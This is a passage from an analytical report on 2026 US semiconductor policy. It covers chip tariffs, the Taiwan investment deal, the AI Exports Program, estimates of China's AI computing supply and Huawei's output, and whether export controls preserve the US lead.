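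That finding could support a tariff on nearly every imported chip, but the duty President Trump imposed in January 2026 is very narrow. It applies to chips that fall within either of two ranges of total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth, set in the annex to his proclamation. The first is 14,000 to 17,500 TPP with 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, which fits Nvidia's H200. The second is 20,800 to 21,100 TPP with 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second, which fits AMD's MI325X. Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026) names the same two chips. The H100's memory is too slow for either range and the B200 is too fast, so neither chip is subject to the duty.

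The duty also covers products that contain these chips, such as servers, according to Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*. Most American users are exempt, but the importer must be able to prove how the buyer will use the chips. EY (2026) advised companies to prepare documents to prove this.

The data-centre exemption covers only facilities above 100 megawatts, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association. That is enough power for about 50,000 Blackwell chips, at roughly 2 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server and cooling. A smaller operator buying H200s would need another exemption, such as the one for start-ups.

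### A second phase

The January proclamation raised the possibility of much broader tariffs later, with a programme to reduce them for companies that invest in American production. The Commerce Department was due to report on chips for data centres by July 1 so that the president could decide whether to change the duty. The department had not published the report by August 27, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

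By then, the administration was considering tariffs on laptops, games consoles and servers, and might drop the data-centre exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said a broad tariff would spare companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). CCIA said in October that the data-centre exemption was still under review.

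The administration's new November tariffs on countries it accuses of overproduction exclude semiconductors, other goods covered by Section 232, and IT equipment, according to 안 (2026) in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times.

### Taiwan's import allowances

On January 15, 2026, the day the chip duty took effect, the Commerce Department announced a trade agreement with Taiwan. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government would guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. In return, the United States would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the companies' $250 billion included $100 billion that TSMC had already pledged in 2025.

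The agreement also protects Taiwanese chipmakers from future Section 232 tariffs if they build in the United States. While a company is building a factory, it can import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying the tariffs. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

If TSMC built a plant with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month, it could import the equivalent of 250,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction and pay a reduced rate on imports above that. Once the plant was finished, the duty-free allowance would fall to 150,000 wafers a month. The plant would add 100,000, so TSMC could still supply American customers with 250,000 wafers a month without paying the tariff.

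These allowances are worth little under the January duty, which most American buyers don't pay. They would matter if a second phase taxed chips broadly. Their value to AI companies would then depend on whether TSMC could transfer its allowance to the server makers and cloud companies that usually import the finished servers.

The two governments also differ on how much production should move. Lutnick has spoken of bringing 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible.

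### What a server buyer pays

The table shows the duty on a $400,000 server with eight AI chips, assuming customs officers tax its full value.

| Purchase | Duty |
|---|---|
| H200 server for an exempt American data centre | None |
| H200 server with no exemption | $100,000 |
| B200 server for any American buyer | None |
| Either server under a broad 25% tariff with no exemption | $100,000 |

The tax credit has a much smaller effect on the price. If a foundry charges $2,000 to make and package each processor, or $16,000 for the server, and factories and machines account for half of that, taking 35% off the capital cost would save $2,800. That is 0.7% of the server's price, if the foundry passes on the full saving. Buyers may not get even that, because American production costs more. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost between 5% and 20% more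 than those from Taiwan, which would add $800 to $3,200 to the cost of this server. The credit may therefore make American chips competitive without making servers cheaper.

A broad tariff could also undo part of the credit if it covered chipmaking machines. A $200 million imported lithography machine costs a factory $130 million after the credit. A 25% duty would raise the price to $250 million, or $162.5 million after the credit, offsetting nearly half of the original $70 million saving.

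Supporters of tariffs say that subsidies alone don't guarantee customers for American factories, and that a tariff gives buyers a reason to switch to American-made chips. That works only if those chips are available. Until more packaging plants open in the United States, a tariff could also fall on processors that are made in Arizona, packaged in Asia, and then imported.

Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that computer processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the United States almost duty-free in the first half of 2026. Hsiao credits the data-centre exemption, though many of these machines probably fell outside the duty's narrow ranges anyway. A 25% tariff on all of them would have cost importers $35.8 billion in six months, more than all the CHIPS factory grants awarded by July.

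CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that a 25% tariff on chips and servers for data centres would act as a 15.6% tax on data centre construction, which implies that chips and servers make up about 62% of the cost and that buyers bear the whole duty. He estimated that the tariff would put at risk 474,000 jobs and about $900 billion of investment planned for 2027 to 2031, or $180 billion a year, equal to 0.56% of GDP. His June estimate of the annual cost was $90 billion, based on lower spending plans and an earlier period.

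The 15.6% figure is easier to defend than the $900 billion. Nvidia has high profit margins and could absorb part of the duty, and companies racing to build AI might pay more instead of building less. If investment fell by only half as much as Wagener assumes, the amount at risk would be $450 billion. CCIA also represents companies that would pay the tariff.

Wagener also disputes that a surge in the number of imported machines explains the growing trade deficit with Mexico, where many servers are assembled. The number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. He concludes that a tariff would only raise prices further. But a 2025 AI server is far more powerful than a typical 2019 server, so much of the increase in average value reflects a change in what Americans are buying.

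## The smaller roles of the State Department and NTIA

The State Department votes on disputed chip export licences but doesn't write the export rules. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, neither writes the rules nor takes part in licensing. Each received a CHIPS Act fund and has taken on some AI work, but little of this changes who can get AI chips. The American AI Exports Program could matter more. The Commerce Department's trade agency runs it, with the State Department's help, to sell American AI systems abroad.

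| Activity | Run by | Effect on AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million international fund | State Department | Small and indirect, through training and supply chains |
| Pax Silica | State Department | Indirect, with no exemption from chip licences |
| Wireless fund | NTIA | None |
| Report on open-weight models | NTIA | Concerned access to models, not chips |
| Data-centre inquiry | NTIA | Collected comments but set no rules |
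| American AI Exports Program | International Trade Administration | Can speed up licence reviews and help foreign buyers find financing |

### The international fund and talks with allies

The CHIPS Act gave the State Department $100 million a year for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 to run the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund. The department can spend it on secure telecommunications as well as chip supply chains, so chips get only part of the $500 million.

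For semiconductors, the department looked for countries that could take on more assembly, testing and packaging, which are concentrated in East Asia. By September 2024 it had announced partnerships with Costa Rica, Panama, Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines, Mexico, Kenya and India. These usually began with a review of the country's chip industry, workforce and infrastructure. The fund also gave Arizona State University $13.8 million for a programme to train workers in several of these countries.

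None of the eight makes advanced AI processors, and chip companies rarely choose where to put a plant based on sums this small. In July 2025, Intel announced it would move its assembly and testing work from Costa Rica, one of the fund's first partners, to Vietnam and Malaysia.

The department also tries to persuade other governments to match American export controls. Its traditional forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on lists of sensitive goods and apply them under their own laws. Any member, including Russia, can block a change, so the United States has negotiated its main chip controls directly with a few allies. White House national security staff, rather than the State Department, led the talks with Japan and the Netherlands that ended in January 2023.

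The MATCH Act, part of the pending defence bill, would put more pressure on allies. The House version of that bill also included a State Department authorisation, but the bill's chip measures would leave licensing with the Commerce Department.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to make the AI supply chain more secure, from minerals and energy to chips and computing. According to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the initiative's founding declaration with the United States on December 12, 2025. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors, had only guest status at first, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

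India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, according to Lokmat Times's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). A larger group signed at a Washington summit that June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties, while the State Department listed ten, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) put the total at 24 countries.

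Members of Pax Silica commit to fairly little. They don't have to adopt American chip thresholds or buy American chips. The declaration calls reliable supply chains indispensable to their shared economic security. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission described the EU's signature as a commitment to work with partners on AI and supply-chain security. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration that favours pro-growth AI policies over strict regulation.

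The department's most practical project so far is Pax Pass, a platform it announced in June for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. By August the department had launched a programme to speed up trade in such goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

Singapore's experience suggests that Pax Silica membership doesn't make American chips easier to obtain. Eleven months after Singapore signed the declaration, BIS made it one of the five countries covered by the new licence requirement. The commerce secretary can add a country after consulting only the national security adviser, so the State Department might have no say even if that country is a Pax Silica member.

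### What NTIA does

NTIA's $1.5 billion fund, which was meant to run for ten years, supports open radio access networks. These networks let a phone company combine radios and software from different suppliers instead of buying a complete system from one. The aim is to create more alternatives to Huawei and the few other large equipment makers.

In its first round, NTIA awarded about $140 million to 17 projects, including $42 million for a testing centre in the Dallas area run by a group led by AT&T and Verizon. It offered up to $420 million more in May 2024. The July 2025 tax law cancelled the money NTIA had not yet committed, so the fund will not pay out the full $1.5 billion.

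NTIA has also studied open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. President Biden requested the study in an October 2023 executive order. NTIA's July 2024 report recommended that the government monitor the models for risks but not restrict them at that point. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models and asked NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt them. Users still need chips to run a downloaded model, so neither document gave anyone more computing power.

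The agency's work came closer to computing in September 2024, when it asked for public comments on what was holding back data centres, including electricity, supply chains and a shortage of workers. Other agencies have since handled the main federal decisions about sites and permits. Trump's July 2025 order on data-centre permits, for example, relies on the Interior and Energy Departments and the Environmental Protection Agency, among others.

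In December 2025, Trump directed NTIA to make states ineligible for some leftover federal broadband money if they have AI laws that the administration considers onerous. This could affect how states regulate AI companies, but it does not determine where chips go.

### How a company proposes an AI export package

Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it on October 21, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. The International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, began accepting proposals on April 1, 2026. The Commerce Department now calls the program the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence".

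Each proposal comes from a consortium, a group of companies that an American "anchor" company leads. The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The group must offer five layers:

1. Hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers and cloud services
2. Systems for preparing and labelling data
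3. AI models
4. Security for the models and systems
5. Applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or finance

The consortium must name at least one target country or region and describe its foreign competition there. It doesn't need a customer.

The ownership rules bar companies from China and other countries of concern from joining a consortium or working for it as subcontractors. Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company behind the AI model, but an open-weight model meets this requirement if a qualifying American company installs and supports it. An American firm could therefore offer a French open-weight model, but not one from DeepSeek.

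American content should also make up at least 51% of the value of the hardware layer. The test depends on where the hardware is made, so an American brand is not enough. If foreign parts and assembly in the servers account for $60 million of a package's $100 million in hardware, the American share can be at most 40%. When a package misses the target, the department could ask for changes or still approve it. Some consortia may need that flexibility because most AI processors come from Taiwan.

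In exceptional cases, a foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the model, but only in a package for its home country. For example, a South Korean chipmaker could be the main hardware supplier in a package for South Korea but not in one for Indonesia.

### Who approves a package

The commerce secretary decides whether a package is in the national interest after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the White House science office. The State Department's advice does not bind the secretary. The process has no scoring formula and no limit on the number of packages.

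Reasons for refusal include failing the ownership rules, weak cybersecurity, and security concerns about the people involved. The US Department of Commerce's *FAQs* give the example of someone associated with a member company who is under criminal investigation over export controls. A rejected group can revise and resubmit its proposal.

The department received 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It had planned to check each one for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 calendar days. A complete application filed on the last day was therefore due an answer by about September 19. The department named the first 33 consortia on November 16, about eight weeks after that date.

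The 33 consortia have only 19 anchors because some companies lead several groups. The anchors include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (IANS, 2026). Under one package, Salesforce would supply AI agents that run on its own cloud architecture and use either its own models or other companies', according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Such a package is mostly software, so we can't infer much from the approval of 33 packages about how many chips will go abroad.

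### Financing and faster licences

American officials help approved groups meet foreign governments, and the groups' packages go on a "menu" for foreign buyers. The groups also get priority for federal financing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) mentions loans, guarantees and technical assistance through the Economic Diplomacy Action Group. The secretary of state chairs the Action Group, which probably gives the State Department more influence over the programme than its advice on individual packages does.

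The Export-Import Bank, the federal agency that finances foreign purchases of American goods, could provide much of the money. According to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*, the bank had more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity, and a proposal in Congress could raise its total limit to $205 billion. Each loan must still meet the bank's standards.

Approval of an AI consortium does not change any export rule. The US Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page says BIS will give priority to approved groups' licence applications, but the review policy stays the same, and the call for proposals says BIS may still refuse them a licence.

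That priority helps little in Germany or Japan, where companies generally need no licence for AI chips. American cloud companies also have less need for it in Malaysia or Indonesia, where they are already exempt from the five-country requirement. It would help most when a local company in Malaysia or Indonesia wants to own the chips, or when the buyer is in the Gulf.

Approval is also weak evidence of who will eventually use the chips. A consortium can apply without a customer, so it only has to give preliminary information about export-control issues. BIS has to vet the actual buyer later, and a faster review leaves less time to find a hidden Chinese owner.

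### Spreading American technology while restricting it

The case for promoting exports is that customers keep using the technology they start with. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the country with the largest "ecosystem" of developers and software will win the AI race. It cites Nvidia, whose chips benefit from its CUDA programming software. A ministry that trains its staff on an American system will find it costly to switch to Huawei later.

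Nvidia makes the same argument for selling chips to China, but it is stronger for countries such as Indonesia or Kenya. They have no equivalent of Huawei to protect, and Washington has less reason to fear how their armed forces would use AI. The main security risk is that the chips, or access to them, will pass to someone else.

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil argued that the administration should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy and not simply approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The programme's rules partly address this by favouring markets where American help could determine whether American technology beats Chinese technology, but the commerce secretary can approve a package for any market. Salesforce supported government work in more than 30 countries before its selection, so it is hard to know how many of its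 future sales will be due to the programme.

In November 2026, the administration pursued both aims. BIS announced its restrictions on overseas data centres on a Sunday, and the Commerce Department named the approved consortia the next day. The two policies are compatible if American companies, which BIS can police more easily, own the computing that other countries use. That arrangement is less attractive to a government that wants to control its own AI systems. If its American options are to rent from Microsoft or wait for a licence, it may prefer a Chinese offer with weaker chips but fewer conditions.

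The administration has also agreed to very large exports outside the programme. In November, it announced a partnership that would allow Qatar to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). At $50,000 each, even $20 billion would buy 400,000 chips. The commerce secretary promotes such deals and also oversees BIS, which licenses them. This makes it harder for BIS to refuse a sale after the secretary has announced it.

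A second route into the programme opened on November 30 for groups that form around a specific foreign deal. These groups need to offer only the layers the buyer wants. Their applications should make it easier to judge whether the programme takes business away from China, because officials will know who the buyer is and can ask whether it was seriously considering a Chinese supplier.

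## What the measures have done to the supply of AI computing

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. American controls are one reason for the difference, but nobody can say how much of it they explain, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have bought without them.

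Chinese firms also have less revenue to spend on chips. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than those two companies even in an open market, though the chip shortage also limits what they can earn. Beijing has also limited the supply by discouraging purchases of the H20 and holding back H200s that Washington had licensed.

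### How researchers count computing power

Most estimates of computing supply are in "H100-equivalents", a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Like total processing performance (TPP), this measure ignores memory, so the 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as about 224,000 H100s despite their fast memory.

Estimates of the supply of AI computing usually start with chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so it misses China's smaller chip companies. A chip may also sit in a warehouse for months after it is sold. Customs records help show where chips went, but different countries' records don't always agree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

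Lists of known data centres are incomplete. One widely used list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power in March 2025. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the figures for China in such lists as a lower bound, because little information about the country's computing infrastructure is public.

Satellite images can fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to track a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Analysts estimate a building's power use from its cooling equipment, then estimate how many chips that power could run. Moving fans or water vapour above the cooling towers suggest that a building is operating. By August 2026, the site had an estimated 170 megawatts for its computers and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

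A photograph can't show whether the racks inside are full. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% are, based on a reported figure for the surrounding district. If the true share were 50%, the site would have about 53,000 H100-equivalents, and if every rack were full it would have about 107,000.

### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents has four parts.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
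|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. The rental figure is the least reliable because it comes from a simulation built on reports about particular data centres, with a multiplier to account for data centres that nobody has found. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives much wider bounds for rentals, from 670,000 to 9 million. The smuggling figure is about 200,000 below the median in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

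ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading designers had sold worldwide. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. Its figure is lower mostly because it leaves out rented chips, smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese brands. Without those, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.16 million, or 5.8%.

China's official figures are lower than ChinaTalk's. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, writes that the government reported 788 exaflops (788 quintillion operations per second at 16 bits) for June 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100s. The research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year, or about 1.05 million H100s, while ChinaTalk's figures imply 1.8 million inside the country. Official counts may miss smuggled chips and some private data centres. Tao also cites a RAND finding that the American advantage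 in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold, which is larger than the gap in total computing.

### What Chinese factories produce

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's figures are 4.5 million and 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's expected 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Using the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, the share would still be only 6%.

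Huawei accounts for about 78% of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate. Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu supply most of the rest. If Huawei's share is the same in 2026, Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. Epoch AI estimated the 2026 total by adding up the production that each source of memory could support.

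| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these figures, a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory, and only 16% use Chinese HBM. This is some of the best evidence that the December 2024 memory controls have had an effect. Half of Huawei's output is now a chip without HBM, which has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei also made its processor dies about 40% smaller than the 910C's, probably because too few of SMIC's large dies work.

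Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's projected output. If Chinese memory makers expand as fast as optimists expect, Huawei's output could grow to 12 million to 18 million in 2030, which would still be less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

The Council on Foreign Relations goes further and argues that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, under which a thirteenfold increase would be enough to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 level. Both put Huawei far behind, but the hundredfold claim probably overstates the gap.

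### Training models and serving users

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote large amounts to research. An executive at Huawei, which has an interest in playing down the shortage, said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

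Both accounts have some truth in them, because Huawei's chips are much better at running models than at training them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, compared Huawei's chips with Nvidia's GB300:

| Task | Huawei chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Running models | 3 to 5 |
| Training leading models | 8 to 10 |

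The comparison followed a leak of Liang's remarks to investors in July 2026. He reportedly said DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham estimated that those chips could process 3.1 trillion to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's larger V4 model, and several times more with its smaller one. Demand for DeepSeek's paid services was roughly 3 trillion to 10 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek could therefore plausibly serve its paying customers with mostly Chinese chips.

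Training is harder because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly, and one failure can hold up the rest. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented.

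At least one attempt has since succeeded. In June 2026, the Chinese delivery company Meituan said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham judged the claim technically feasible and estimated that the final run took about 33 days. About 8,800 H100s could have done the same work in that time, at the 400 trillion operations per second per processor assumed earlier. By that estimate, Meituan needed nearly six domestic chips for each H100. Meituan did not publish the run's actual duration or how much of the chips' peak speed it used.

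The final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a new model. Developers use the rest to test designs, train smaller versions and improve the finished model. A company with few chips can save them for one big run, but it can try fewer ideas beforehand.

Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* offers another sign that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia for training. It checked the documentation of the 4,000 most downloaded open-weight models in May 2026 and found only one notable developer, Zhipu, that disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. However, many developers don't disclose their hardware, and some may have political reasons for withholding it.

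Chinese companies can also train models on rented chips. Distance seems less likely to prevent large training runs than ChinaTalk suggested, because the chips need fast links to each other but not to China. A company could send its data to a cluster in Malaysia once and do all the training there. Chinese rules on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

### The gap between the best models

For most of 2026, Chinese models were catching up with American ones. In April, the U.S. government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper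 China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%.

By December 8, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 4 points in January.

Part of that change is because the test now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks. But new American models also widened the gap from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month. The November rule on overseas data centres cannot explain the wider gap, since it was less than three weeks old and existing operators still had time to apply for licences.

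A Chinese model can match its American rivals in conversation and still be well behind them on long, difficult tasks. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, where users vote for the answers they prefer, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But when British and American government testers had K3 attack a simulated company network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

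Chips are only one influence on these scores. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) identifies a crackdown on distillation as another pressure on Chinese developers. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. If American companies block it, Chinese models could fall further behind even if the supply of chips stayed the same.

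Chinese developers have also reduced how much computing they need. Both LongCat and K3 use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each token. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion per token, so training it on 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations. Using every parameter would have taken about 33 times as many.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links China's shift towards efficient models and domestic chips to the restrictions. Scarcity gives developers a reason to economise, but mixture-of-experts designs, one way of doing so, are older than the controls, and American companies use them too. Once a method is public, companies with more chips can also use it.

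### Advanced chips made in America

TSMC's first Phoenix plant has produced the clearest results so far of any factory that received CHIPS Act money. It began large-scale production in late 2024, and TSMC reported yields similar to those in Taiwan. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there.

The plant could be important to the supply of AI chips. TSMC originally announced a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 60 large Blackwell dies, and each chip uses two, so a plant of that size could produce about 600,000 chips a month, before losses, if it made nothing else. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 490,000 a month in 2026. But the plant also makes chips for Apple and other customers, and TSMC does not publish its output by product.

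Those wafers still need packaging and memory to become working AI processors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks advanced logic wafers, TSMC's packaging and HBM as three critical inputs. Arizona has added to the supply of wafers, but the packaging is still mostly done in Taiwan and the memory comes mainly from Asia. Amkor planned to start production at its Arizona packaging plant in early 2028, and SK Hynix planned to start packaging HBM in Indiana later that year. Until such plants open, a blockade of Taiwan could stop the supply of finished AI chips even if the Phoenix plant kept running.

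The first plant also cannot make Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. It uses a 4-nanometre process, which suits Blackwell, but Rubin needs a 3-nanometre one. TSMC planned to introduce the 3-nanometre process at its second Phoenix plant in 2027. Intel makes advanced chips in Arizona too, but they are mainly processors for personal computers and servers, not the accelerators that do most AI work.

Epoch AI traced chips through national economic accounts and estimated that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the American economy. The estimate covers chips in cars, phones and factory machines as well as AI chips.

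### What exports cost American buyers

The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong equal about 2.6% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, but about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output. The shipment therefore matters far more to China's supply than to America's.

The loss to American buyers looks larger when measured in memory, which is scarce. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288, so those 600,000 chips contain enough memory for about 294,000 B300s, or 5% of the chips Nvidia is expected to ship this year. If Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s, a scenario the Council on Foreign Relations considered, their memory would be enough for nearly 1.5 million B300s, a quarter of this year's expected shipments. These figures assume that manufacturers could use the same memory capacity for either chip. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia is already reducing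 the memory in its next flagship processor because of high costs and limited supply.

Licensed H200 sales have been too small to affect American prices much. The estimated 80,000 chips sold in the quarter that ended in October contained less than 3% as much memory as Nvidia ships in an average quarter, if every chip it ships is counted as a B300. Rentals to Chinese customers may have affected prices more, since B300 rental prices reportedly fell in November when Asian operators offered Americans the capacity they had meant for those customers.

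Universities and small firms compete for chips mainly with large American companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their size helps them reserve chips years in advance and negotiate prices. A university with a $2 million grant can buy five eight-chip servers at $400,000 each. If exports raised prices by 5%, it would need another $100,000.

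Small buyers can rent computing power from the large companies, and most AI computing power does not yet go to the leading AI developers, though Epoch AI expects their share to grow much larger within a few years. New AI computing capacity worldwide doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a shipment that makes up 5% of supply today would make up about 2% a year later.

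### Whether the controls work

Supporters say the controls prolong the U.S. lead over China, and the hardware evidence supports this. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The first Huawei Ascend chip with a peak speed close to that of Nvidia's B200 is due in late 2028, four years after the B200 came out.

Critics can reply that a lead of several years in chips has produced a lead of only months in models. Efficient designs, distillation, smuggling and rented computing partly explain this. But a country with few chips might match a rival's best model and still be unable to run as many copies of it. The number of copies matters more as AI takes over research, because that work requires chips as well as a good model. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from less than 1% to 26%.

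A more serious objection is that the controls help Chinese companies compete with American chipmakers. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power after the United States restricted the H20 in 2025. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in its software, and fixing them makes the chips more attractive to later customers. Nvidia improved its own software in much the same way. Chinese memory makers are benefiting too. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, the country's largest memory maker.

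But Huawei's production is currently limited by a shortage of memory rather than a lack of customers. If it can already sell every chip it makes, banning Nvidia's chips does not let it make more this year. The ban lets Huawei charge higher prices and invest more, which could help it make more chips by 2030, particularly if the equipment and memory controls fail.

Chip companies also argue that lost sales reduce American research. So far, Nvidia's research spending has grown as the controls tightened, from $7.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later. It might have spent even more with full access to China, but other customers have wanted nearly everything it could make. In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia even sold about $650 million worth of H20s, which it had built for China, to a buyer outside the country. The argument is stronger for toolmakers,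 because they rely heavily on Chinese customers and few other places are building so many chip factories.

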